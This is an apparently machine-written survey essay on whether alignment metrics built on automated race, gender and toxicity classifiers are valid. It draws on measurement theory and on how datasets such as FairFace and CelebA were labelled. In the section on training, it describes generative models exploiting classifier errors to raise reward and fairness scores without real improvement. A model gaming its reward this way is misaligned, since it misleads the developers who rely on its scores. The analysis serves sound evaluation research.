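# Validity of alignment metrics that rely on automated classifiers of race, gender and toxicity

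## How a classifier's labels become a measure of alignment

An automated alignment metric is a number that summarises how closely a generative model's outputs match a chosen standard. A generative model is a program that produces new text or images, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. Alignment here means adjusting the model until its outputs meet the standard, which might be that pictures of doctors show women as well as men, or that a chatbot does not insult its users. People cannot check everything a model produces, so researchers often use another model to label each output. A formula turns the labels into a score, which researchers report in a results table or use to train the generative model further.

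The labelling model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers collect examples, have people label them, and adjust the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly agree with the people's. For a new photograph, the classifier returns a confidence score for each category, such as 0.83 for "female" and 0.17 for "male". These scores look like probabilities, but people would not necessarily label 83 per cent of the faces with that "female" score as female. Someone turns the scores into labels by picking a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a category applies. Changing the threshold can change the labels given to the same pictures.

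Fine-tuning is further training, for a narrower purpose, after a model's main training. One common method gives each output a reward, a number that is high when the output is the sort the developers want, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. Any procedure that returns a number, including a classifier, can supply the reward, so the same classifier can be used both to measure a model and to train it.

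### One hundred doctors

Suppose a researcher gives an image generator the prompt "a photo of a doctor" and generates 100 images. A face detector finds a face in 96 of them, and a gender classifier labels 72 of the faces "male" and 24 "female". The group share of women, meaning the fraction of classified faces labelled "female", is 24 out of 96, or 25 per cent. The target distribution, meaning the shares the model is supposed to produce, is 50 per cent each, so the share of women is 25 percentage points below target.

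Small decisions about procedure change the measured share of women. Suppose a classifier labels 24 of 96 faces "female", and 12 of the 96 labels, including 8 of the "female" ones, have a confidence below 0.7. If a researcher discards those 12, the share of women falls from 25 per cent to 19 per cent (16 of 84).

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied the same chain to Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. To measure gender bias, they generated 60 images for each of 50 occupations. Their bias score is the gap between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups: bias = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × the sum, over all pairs i and j, of |freq(i) − freq(j)|, where K is the number of groups and freq(i) is the share of group i. With two genders, this is the difference between the two shares, so the invented doctors score 0.75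 − 0.25 = 0.50. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and fine-tuning for gender lowered the average to 0.23. With only 60 images, even a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would score about 0.10 on average by chance.

A figure like 0.23 depends on many human judgements that the results table doesn't show. Annotators labelled the gender of strangers in photographs, and the classifier reproduces their labelling habits. Shen and colleagues used two genders, a limitation they acknowledge. For race, they started with the categories in FairFace, a dataset of labelled face photographs, and merged them into four broader classes because classifiers struggled to tell some of them apart. One of the four combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic faces, so a generator that drew only White people would get the same racial bias score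 as one that drew an even mix of those three groups.

Accuracy checks do not reveal these decisions. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in image generators, calls its gender and race predictor the crucial component of its analysis and defends the choice of predictor with a test in which it scored 100% on gender. Because accuracy is calculated against reference labels, a perfect score shows that the predictor agreed with whoever wrote those labels, but not that the labels were right.

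### Twenty-five continuations

In the text version of the chain, a language model continues half a sentence 25 times, and a classifier gives each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. If 22 of the scores average 0.08 and the other three are 0.31, 0.44 and 0.62, the mean is about 0.13, but the researcher keeps only the highest score, 0.62, as an estimate of the worst a user might see.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) made this procedure standard. It split 100,000 English sentences from the web in half and used the first halves as prompts. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, scored 0.51 and 0.48 respectively.

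GPT-2 could have a toxicity probability of 0.48 even if only 2.6 per cent of its continuations, rather than half, were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk and each continuation were an independent draw, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48. *Aya Model* (2024), the report on a multilingual language model, notes that both metrics rise as the number of continuations grows. In the invented example, a researcher who drew only 10 of the 25 continuations would miss the one that scored 0.62 three times out of five.

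The scores came from Perspective API, a free web service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Its developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Human readers had labelled the comments for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found no documentation of who those readers were. Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective to sort their prompts into toxic and non-toxic, so the same classifier defined the test conditions and scored the answers.

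The researchers relied on a tool because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far more than people could read. Three of them read a small sample as a check. Their judgements agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of human-written documents but on 80 per cent of GPT-2's output, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The metric applies only to machine-generated text, where the agreement was weaker.

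*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, used this chain again with the same prompts and the same scorer. The chain cannot be run in this form after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of operation.

### What makes a category contested

When annotators disagree, often one of them has made a mistake. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, used two statements about a painting to distinguish such disagreements from deeper ones. People who argue over "this picture is painted in oils" agree on what the words mean, so examining the paint will settle the matter. People who argue over "this picture is a work of art" may agree on every physical fact but hold different standards for what counts as art. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use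 "inevitably involves endless disputes" of this sort.

Gallie set several conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The concept must be appraisive, meaning it credits something with value. What it credits must have several parts that reasonable people can rank differently, and the standard must stay open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others contest its usage. To exclude concepts that are merely confused, Gallie also required that all sides trace their usage to a shared exemplar, and that their rivalry could plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, gives a modern example from medicine, in which one camp bases professionalism on doctors' autonomy and another on their accountability to the public, and neither is wrong about the facts.

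Toxicity fits this account fairly well. Calling a comment toxic is a value judgement, although a negative one, whereas Gallie's examples are terms of praise. People also give different weight to the parts of that judgement, such as rudeness, hostility towards a group, and the effect on a conversation. Two annotators can understand a joke between friends equally well and still disagree about whether it is toxic.

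Race and gender fit Gallie's term less neatly, because calling someone "Asian" or "female" neither praises nor blames them. People dispute what these categories are, where their boundaries lie and who has the authority to place a person in them. Some philosophers hold that races do not exist, others that societies construct them, and others that they are real biological populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records disagreement, even among those who think that societies construct race, about whether race is conceivable without a racial hierarchy. To cover both examples, a contested category must therefore be defined more broadly than Gallie's term. It is any social category whose definition or boundaries informed people dispute, so that no single labelling is generally accepted as correct.

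Race and gender labels sort people, or pictures of people, and a fault can lie only in the shares across many pictures, since one picture of a male doctor is unobjectionable. Toxicity labels apply to speech, where a single text can be at fault, and the usual aim is to make the score as low as possible. A generated face belongs to nobody, so no one's own identification can correct its label, and a classifier can at most predict a perceived attribute, the category that an observer would assign from appearance. For speech, the missing evidence is the situation. Perspective scores each text on its own and, as Hartmann and colleagues stress, gives the same words the same score regardless of who says them to whom.

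The target can be as disputed as the labels. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats fairness as an essentially contested construct, where a construct is the explicitly defined concept that a measurement is meant to capture. For pictures of doctors, one could defend a target of equal shares or one that matches the actual profession, and whether 25 per cent counts as a failure depends on that choice. Shen and colleagues let the user choose the target, and demonstrate this with a target of 75 per cent young and 25 per cent old.

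### Monitoring, comparing, training

How much these difficulties matter depends on how the labels are used. The least demanding use is monitoring, in which a developer watches one model for large departures from a standard or for sudden changes. If a classifier that mislabels only a few faces in every hundred labels 95 of 100 doctors "male", its mistakes cannot have produced that result from balanced output. Monitoring requires errors that are small relative to the effect and roughly constant over time. The case for automated metrics is strongest here because they are cheap, they apply one rule to every output, and many of the biases that people care about are large.

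Comparing models also requires the classifier's errors to affect each model equally. Suppose that one generator tends to produce photographs and another watercolours, and that the classifier more often mistakes short-haired women for men in watercolours. The watercolour model will look more biased even if both depict the same people. The classifier must also stay the same between measurements. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a public record of versions, and how rescoring the same outputs with the newer version changed the ranking of the 37 language models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite.

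Classifier labels are hardest to rely on when they are used to train a model, because they must then be correct on outputs that do not exist yet. Optimisation also favours any output that scores well, including those that score well because the classifier is wrong about them. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used one minus the Perspective score as the reward for a language model, then tested the result on Perspective scores over 25 continuations. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with images, using its own classifiers of gender, age and race for both the reward and the fairness score, which rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The paper took the joint rise of reward and score as proof that the model had not learned to exploit the reward. This is weak evidence, because a generator that exploited errors in the classifiers would also have raised both numbers. An evaluation is circular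 when it tests a model with the same classifier that was used to train it, or a closely related one.

Shen and colleagues trained separate classifiers for testing. Even so, when they fine-tuned the part of Stable Diffusion that forms the picture, rather than the part that interprets the prompt, some of the resulting faces looked like one gender to a human viewer while the classifier predicted the other. This model's bias score was 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 of the version they recommend, so the score barely reflected the problem. A fall from 0.67 to 0.22 may mean that the generator now depicts more women, or that it has become better at producing whatever the classifier counts as a woman.

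## What makes a measurement of a social category valid

A classifier's labels can support a conclusion about how a generator depicts women only if the labels measure what the researcher takes them to measure. Psychologists and political scientists have worked on this problem for decades because anxiety and democracy, unlike length, cannot be measured directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the stated construct.

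### From a loose idea to a number

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described measurement as a descent through four levels. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to generative AI, using the example of a language system whose outputs may demean social groups.

The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by "demeaning", about any group. Systematisation narrows this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that can serve as the construct. Wallach and colleagues begin by choosing groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Following earlier research, they then define demeaning text as text that has dehumanising or offensive associations, or that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two readers could still apply that definition differently,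 so they also name linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals. Each pattern has an indicator, a variable that records how often it occurs in an output. The amount of demeaning text is the sum of the indicators.

The third level is the instrument, the concrete procedure that turns the construct into numbers, such as a labelling guideline, classifier or scoring rule. Choosing this procedure is called operationalisation. Wallach and colleagues describe an instrument that uses human annotators. These could be sociolinguists, who are good at spotting the patterns; members of the groups, who bring their own experience; or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and cost least but may need more training. All of them need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and pilot runs to expose ambiguities.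 An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), used a classifier as the instrument instead.

The fourth level consists of the measurements. An output that calls older people "dead wood" and "a cancer on the budget" scores 2, one point for comparing them to an object and one for comparing them to a disease. The classifier in the 2024 version records only whether patterns are present, so it would give an output with ten such insults the same label as an output with one.

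A total also depends on which outputs someone collects. A researcher who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter can randomly sample recent conversations, while a developer looking for weaknesses can deliberately provoke the system. A system that nobody has used yet has no conversations to sample, and messages to an older system are a poor substitute because what users write depends on the system's previous reply. Gehman and colleagues reported scores for models' continuations of sentences from the web, which are a different population from a chatbot's replies to its users.

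### Disputes about the definition and disputes about the instrument

Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument because different people can spot the faults in each. Members of the chosen groups might object that the list of patterns omits slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". A more accurate classifier would not fix this, since the fault is in the definition. An auditor might find a bug that drops one pattern from the total, which a programmer can fix without any view on what demeans people. When a project has no written definition, the choices about meaning are made in code and annotation guidelines, where few people outside machine learning can find or dispute them.

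The paper criticises StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, for having crowdworkers apply a broad definition of a stereotype without first making it more precise. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts.

When people disagree about what a category means, evidence about a test cannot settle whether the test measures it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the founding paper on the subject, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine two psychologists who define "aggressiveness" differently. The first means open assault, and the second also includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Similarly, some people use "hate speech" to mean speech that promotes violence,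 and others use it to mean speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A classifier that catches only calls to violence could be a good measure of hate speech in the first sense but a poor one in the second.

*Measurement and Fairness* interprets the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend, as a disagreement about which idea of fairness should count. An investigation found that the program wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. A program like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ.

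Practical difficulties can also change a definition almost unnoticed. Shen and colleagues merged racial categories to suit their classifiers, which made the instrument more accurate but also replaced the construct with a coarser one. Wallach and colleagues accept that researchers will revise their definitions because of cost and feasibility. If the definition is written down, readers can at least see that it has changed.

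### Repeatable and wrong

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next and make an instrument unreliable, from systematic errors, which push in the same direction every time and make it invalid. *Measurement and Fairness* concentrates on test–retest reliability, which means that measurements taken at different times should agree if the thing measured has not changed. In its example of failure, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

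A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same file the same score every time, so its errors rarely show up as inconsistent scores. Suppose a classifier labels every short-haired face "male", and a generator produces 1,000 faces that any viewer would call women, 200 of them with short hair. The classifier will report 80 per cent women every time it scores those images. Adding another 10,000 images would only bring the estimate closer to 80 per cent, because averaging cancels random errors but not systematic ones. *Measurement and Fairness* gives a similar example from dating websites, where both sexes overstate their height but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not reveal the true height difference between men and women.

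Giving the same output for identical files is only weak evidence that a classifier is reliable. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats reliability as stability under similar but varied conditions. For a face classifier, a researcher could crop or brighten each picture slightly and count the labels that change. For a toxicity classifier, they could correct a spelling mistake and check whether the score changes. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, the scores for the same texts changed, which is a failure of test–retest reliability.

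### Seven kinds of evidence

Validity is a matter of degree, so checking it means gathering evidence rather than running a single test. *Measurement and Fairness* sorts this evidence under seven headings, which Wallach and colleagues call lenses.

Face validity is whether the results look plausible. A researcher can look at the fifty faces that a classifier most confidently labels "Asian", then at the fifty nearest the threshold. This judgement is subjective and plausible results prove little, but many obvious mistakes are a reason to stop.

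Content validity is the extent to which an instrument covers the whole construct and nothing else. To check a toxicity classifier, one could list every kind of behaviour in its definition of toxicity, ask people to write examples of each, and see whether each kind raises the score. Perspective's definition includes disrespect as well as rudeness, so a classifier that responded to swearing but not to politely worded contempt would miss part of the construct. The rule for combining the parts also needs to be justified, because simply counting demeaning patterns would give three mild comparisons a higher score than one call to treat people like vermin.

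Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated. For perceived gender, one could show the generated faces to a new panel of viewers and compare their answers with the labels. Agreement with a second classifier is much weaker evidence if both learned from the same photographs, because they will share mistakes. *Measurement and Fairness* makes this point about COMPAS, which treats arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that did the same.

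A valid measure should also have discriminant validity, meaning that its scores don't vary with things outside the construct. Obituaries and complaints about late trains are sad or angry but insult nobody, so they should get low toxicity scores. To test a face classifier, one could redraw the same person in different lighting or as a watercolour and check that the label stays the same. Hairstyle is a harder case because viewers use it to judge whether a face is a woman's, so it belongs to perceived gender but would contaminate a measure of gender identity. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls such contamination construct-irrelevant variance and warns that people often disagree about what is irrelevant.

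A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts something related to the construct that was not used to build the instrument. Perspective's definition of toxicity mentions people leaving a discussion, so its scores should help predict which comments in real threads make others stop posting. Labels of perceived gender should predict the pronouns viewers use to describe a picture.

A measurement has hypothesis validity if its scores support something that researchers already have good reason to believe. For example, a gender classifier should label pictures made from the prompt "a photo of a woman" as "female" far more often than pictures made from "a photo of a man". Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check on a questionnaire about attitudes to the Church, on which church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. They wanted scores to match group membership only roughly, because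 attitudes in the two groups overlap, and would have distrusted too close a match. Hypothesis validity is not clearly distinct from predictive validity, and some researchers merge the two.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Wallach and colleagues point out that a filter for demeaning text may block answers to members of the groups it should protect when they ask for help writing about their own lives. One could test a toxicity filter for this by collecting such requests from disabled users and counting the harmless answers it blocks. *Measurement and Fairness* especially cautions against inferring race and gender. It recommends relying on people's own reports, and argues that inference is likely to do harm even after careful validation. Labeling a generated face avoids the most direct harm, because there is no real person for the label to wrong. But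 measurements also shape how people understand a construct, so a popular benchmark with two genders and four races can lead people to adopt those categories.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

Researchers disagree about what this evidence is supposed to establish. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. They imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class. If the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, the pattern supports interpreting the scores as a measure of proneness to anxiety.

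Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test. He therefore treated consequences as part of construct validity and rejected the separate "consequential validity" that later lists include. Harm alone does not show that a measurement is invalid. The measurement is at fault if a filter blocks disabled users' answers because the word "disabled" affects its scores, but if accurate scores lead to a harmful decision, the problem is the policy.

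Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Bathroom scales do not measure height, even though taller people tend to weigh more. Research on validity should therefore study how the attribute affects the score.

The two views treat socially constructed categories differently. A follower of Messick can ask whether the evidence supports reading a label as the race that American viewers would perceive in a picture, without deciding whether races exist. The evidence may support that reading when a developer uses the labels to monitor a generator, but not when the same labels serve as a training reward. But people have to share the network of theory behind the construct. Cronbach and Meehl hold that someone who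 rejects this theory cannot accept its author's validation of the construct, and people who dispute what race or toxicity is often reject one another's theories.

On the causal view, a classifier can measure race only if race exists. Even if societies construct race, it may exist and have effects, as money does. But a generated face does not belong to a person, so no person's race could have caused its score. The classifier can then measure only the perceived attribute, which is the picture's tendency to make certain viewers see, say, a Black woman. It can be valid for that attribute if the features of the picture that produce this tendency also drive the score. A classifier that relied on the background could agree with viewers on every picture in a test set and still not measure what they perceive.

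The causal definition requires the attribute to exist but tolerates large errors in measuring it. Newton notes in *The importance of ideas* that a test can therefore be both valid and useless, because the attribute may affect the scores only slightly while other influences affect them much more. A gender classifier that responded slightly to faces and strongly to lighting would be such a test. Shepard (2016) objects in *Validity Reprise and Progress* that simplicity does not make a theory wise, but finds a more substantial argument in the proposal's demand for a theory of how people arrive at their answers.

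*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) defines a test as valid if the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. Whether it is true depends on what "measure" means. Under one theory of measurement, most or all psychological tests measure nothing. Another theory equates the construct with the expected test score, which makes every test valid, but only for its own construct. Anyone who defines toxicity as whatever Perspective scores is adopting this second theory, and can no longer say that another classifier measures toxicity better. Neither logic nor evidence forces a choice between the theories. Borsboom and colleagues concluded, to their own surprise, that validity involves norms and values, as Messick had said.

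A careful developer could gather evidence about each use of the scores, as Messick's view requires, and also run the experiments that the causal view requires. These experiments change one feature of a picture or text at a time and record which changes affect the score.

### Accuracy against reference labels

Developers usually defend an attribute classifier, a model that assigns a race or gender to an image of a person, with its accuracy against reference labels. This is convergent evidence, and it is only as good as the labels. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of treating a patient's counting of the dots in a test drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity". This sign could be checked against a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid for straightening a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign than counting dots. They write, "In some situations the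 criterion is no more valid than the test." Much the same problem arises when an annotator labels a stranger's race or gender after glancing at a photograph.

An instrument can become more reliable than the judgements that first justified it. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, and now they trust it over touch. Thermometers also let people find regularities they had not found by touch, such as nearly constant melting points, which physicists later explained with a theory of heat. Race, gender and toxicity have no comparable regularities against which to check a classifier. A classifier might still improve on individual annotators by smoothing out their mistakes, but when it disagrees with an annotator about a face, the disagreement counts as a classifier error in the accuracy figure, even if the annotator made the mistake.

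Accuracy is also measured only on the kind of input that someone has labelled, so a score of 97 per cent on photographs may not hold for watercolours. Low accuracy is more informative than high accuracy, because a classifier that often disagrees with the reference labels is unfit for the purpose if those labels follow the stated definition. Comparing the classifier's output with the labels takes little work.

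### Objections to the social-science approach

Wallach and colleagues respond to six objections they have heard in conversation. They argue that labelled datasets are not enough because such datasets test only one, very narrow idea of validity. They also argue that measuring the behaviour of AI systems has become a new kind of social science, because people use these systems for subjective, human tasks. They add that the framework should be little extra work for researchers who already think about their assumptions, and that writing those assumptions down lets others check them.

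Some researchers lack the time or money to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues say consultation isn't required, but is probably wise when much depends on the result, and helps most when researchers define the concept and check the measurements. They agree that persuading the field to change would take a lot of work, but say any other reform would too. Computing has gained from similar separations before, as when IBM separated the logical structure of its System/360 computers from the hardware.

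The remaining objection is that current evaluations are flawed but more or less work. *Position* replies that this is no longer good enough now that companies deploy AI so widely, and that without a standard process it is hard to tell which measurements are comparable. This reply is convincing for comparing models and for training, but less so for monitoring, where the effects are often far larger than the errors. *Position* also reports no experiment showing that evaluations built on the framework led to better decisions, and it warns against treating the framework as a cure-all.

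Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a nomological network, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

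## What race and gender classifiers are trained to predict, and where they fail

What a face classifier measures depends on who labelled its training photographs and which categories they could choose from. The FairFace and CelebA datasets supplied the labels for many of the classifiers researchers now apply to generated faces.

### How FairFace and CelebA got their labels

Existing face datasets consisted largely of White faces, so Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected 108,501 photographs with a more even racial mix, mostly from Flickr. They started from the US Census Bureau's racial categories, but treated Latino as a race, on the grounds that people can judge it from a face, and separated groups that they thought looked clearly distinct. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. This left seven categories (although one passage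 mentions "6 races"): White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They used two categories for gender.

Three crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the reference label. If all three disagreed, three new workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded the photograph if those three also disagreed. The racially ambiguous faces most likely to confuse a classifier were therefore also the most likely to be discarded. But gender had only two options, so at least two of any three workers had to agree, and even the most androgynous face received a label.

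Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same photographs and rechecked by hand the faces on which it disagreed with the workers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of such collections, reports that the dataset's curators did the rechecking. Rechecking catches careless mistakes, but not mistakes the model learned from the workers. The finished dataset does not distinguish two-to-one votes from unanimous ones, and Kärkkäinen and Joo do not describe the workers' backgrounds or how often they disagreed in their paper.

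CelebA is older and its labelling is harder to examine. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A commercial labelling company marked each photograph for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Male", "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup". The paper does not describe the labellers or explain how the company settled disagreements. CelebA has no race labels and no separate label for women, who are the people not marked "Male". When Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a gender classifier on CelebA and tested it on photographs from Twitter, news sites and protests, it classified 95 per cent of women correctly but 83 per cent of men, and only 65 per cent of East Asian men. They attribute this to the larger number of women in CelebA.

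### Chosen, perceived and official categories

Perceived categories can differ from self-identified ones and from administrative ones, such as the sex on a passport or the race in a census table. A woman from Delhi who lives in Chicago may think of herself as Punjabi. The US census counts her as Asian, while a FairFace annotator would probably pick "Indian". *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) audited eight image generators using four racial categories, and a picture of her would fall under "Others".

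FairFace and CelebA record perceived categories, but researchers often compare the resulting classifications with administrative data. Wei and colleagues compared the perceived race of generated faces with the racial make-up of the world's population. No direct statistics exist for the latter, so they assigned most countries a single race by region, counting all Europeans as White, and used census figures for countries such as the United States and Canada. They were therefore comparing how faces look with, for the most part, where people live. A generator that produced a true random sample of Europeans would appear to produce too few White people, because some Europeans would not be perceived as White.

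*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares ways of collecting demographic data about real people. Self-reports are probably the most accurate, but many people decline to give them. Labels assigned by other people are more complete but much less accurate, and some attributes, such as sexuality, cannot be determined from a photograph. Predicting the category with a model is cheap and therefore common, but it adds the model's own errors. Andrus and Villeneuve still consider small sets of human-assigned labels useful for testing for discrimination based on appearance. If a landlord turns away an applicant because she looks Black, perceived race is the relevant category even if she would describe herself differently.

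### The case against classifying gender and race

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all of them treated gender as binary. Most also treated it as unchangeable and as something a machine could read from the body. Keyes argues that these assumptions exclude transgender people by design. If gender is physiological and fixed, labeling a trans woman "male" does not count as an error. Better training data cannot solve this problem, because the developers' definition of a correct label already excludes how she describes her own gender. Keyes also warns of practical harm when companies build such software into advertising screens or the doors of public toilets.

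*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial gender classification services on Instagram photographs whose owners had described their own gender in a hashtag. The services did consistently worse on trans men and trans women than on other men and women. They misclassified every non-binary person because none of the services had a suitable category. The study compared the services' labels with self-identified gender, which is the right reference if the purpose is to address or count real people.

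The main critiques of race classification concern what race is. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) object to treating race as a fixed attribute of individuals, like height. They see it as a product of institutions and relationships, with several dimensions that can differ for the same person: how people identify, which box they tick on forms, how strangers see them, how they believe strangers see them, and their physical features and ancestry. A study of police stops and a study of political loyalty need to measure different dimensions. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to choose a dimension deliberately and justify it, rather than use whichever one a dataset contains.

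*Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) argues that a system helps preserve racial inequality whether it uses racial categories or ignores them. American racial categories arose as ranks in a hierarchy, so using them helps keep that hierarchy in place, but a system that ignores them cannot detect racial inequality. The paper proposes that designers first use patterns of segregation in the data, such as who lives near whom, to find the groups that need protection without relying on racial labels. This does not work for generated images, because an invented face has no neighbours, school or income.

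Face datasets define racial categories differently, even when the category names match. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained a classifier on each of several datasets and compared the classifiers' labels for the same faces. Some categories were much less consistent than others. The classifiers agreed most about people who fitted a racial stereotype, and tended to exclude ethnic groups whose members did not.

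Kärkkäinen and Joo's results are consistent with this. They trained a classifier on UTKFace, another labelled collection, and merged FairFace's categories to match. The classifier agreed with FairFace's labels on 80 per cent of White faces but only 69 per cent of the others. Differences between the photographs could explain part of this disagreement, so it does not prove that the annotators used the words differently.

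### A face without an identity

An auditor of an image generator can answer much of this by arguing that a generated face has no identity for a classifier to get wrong. Viewers will still see a man or a woman, and if nearly all of a generator's pictures of judges look like men, viewers learn something false about judges. Wei and colleagues defend their gender labels this way, saying that they measure the proportions of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces, not anyone's identity.

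The reply answers the charge of misgendering the person depicted, but a classifier must be trained on photographs of real people before it can be applied to invented faces, and the people in FairFace's photographs did not choose their labels. The reply also does not justify using only two genders. Viewers may see a face as androgynous, but a classifier limited to "male" and "female" cannot record that, so an audit that uses it could not show that a generator had stopped producing androgynous faces.

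The reply also leaves open whose perception the labels should represent. FairFace used the majority judgment of three Mechanical Turk workers per face. If these workers resembled the site's workforce as a whole, most lived in the United States. Viewers elsewhere may sort faces differently. The Brazilian census, for example, uses the categories white, black, brown, yellow and Indigenous, and has no category for "Latino", one of FairFace's seven races. A claim that 10 per cent of a generator's faces "look Latino" therefore needs to specify who the viewers are.

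Even viewers within one group may perceive the race of the same face differently. Wei and colleagues showed 19 people 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six racial categories, and asked for their first impression of each face's race. Their answers matched the race in the prompt for 97 per cent of Black faces, 96 per cent of Asian faces and 89 per cent of White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and Latino faces Latino and Middle Eastern about equally often. Wei and colleagues conclude that no classifier, however well designed, could reliably separate these groups by appearance.

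The experiment by Wei and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion, because it used generated faces and a small group of viewers recruited through chains of acquaintances. They noticed that some generators produced "Indian" people who looked Latino, so the viewers may have described those pictures correctly. The results do show that perceived race is fairly stable across viewers for some categories, while for others viewers disagree so much that it is barely a single quantity. When viewers split 50 to 30 to 20, the split describes the face better than the most common label does.

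### Skin tone as an alternative

Some researchers avoid racial categories by measuring skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types. The newer Monk scale has ten shades. Software can also calculate a shade from pixel colours, without an annotator.

Kärkkäinen and Joo considered using skin tone as a proxy for race and rejected it. Lighting changes how dark a face looks, skin tone varies widely among people of the same race, and one person's skin tone can change over time. A standard colour measure, calculated for the faces in their dataset, could not distinguish East Asian from White people. Their most important objection is that race has many dimensions and skin tone has only one.

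That is a strong argument against using skin tone as a substitute for race, but a weak one against measuring skin tone itself, because people discriminate by shade within racial groups as well as between them. A generator might draw plenty of Black people and make nearly all of them light-skinned, which an audit by race would miss. Lighting is still a problem for either purpose. If a generator shows labourers in harsh sun and executives in soft office light, the measured shades will differ even if the people have the same skin tone.

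Raters can apply these scales fairly consistently. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) asked trained crowdworkers and professional photographers to label pictures on the Monk scale. Their labels matched those of an expert in the scale well, even in difficult lighting. But annotators from different parts of the world differed systematically, as if they drew the lines between shades in different places. The researchers recommend using annotators from several regions and collecting more labels for each image. Labeling skin tone therefore reduces the problem of whose perception counts but doesn't remove it. Researchers also don't always use a scale's full precision. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* records that one team added automatic Fitzpatrick labels to FairFace with only two values.

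### From Gender Shades to generated faces

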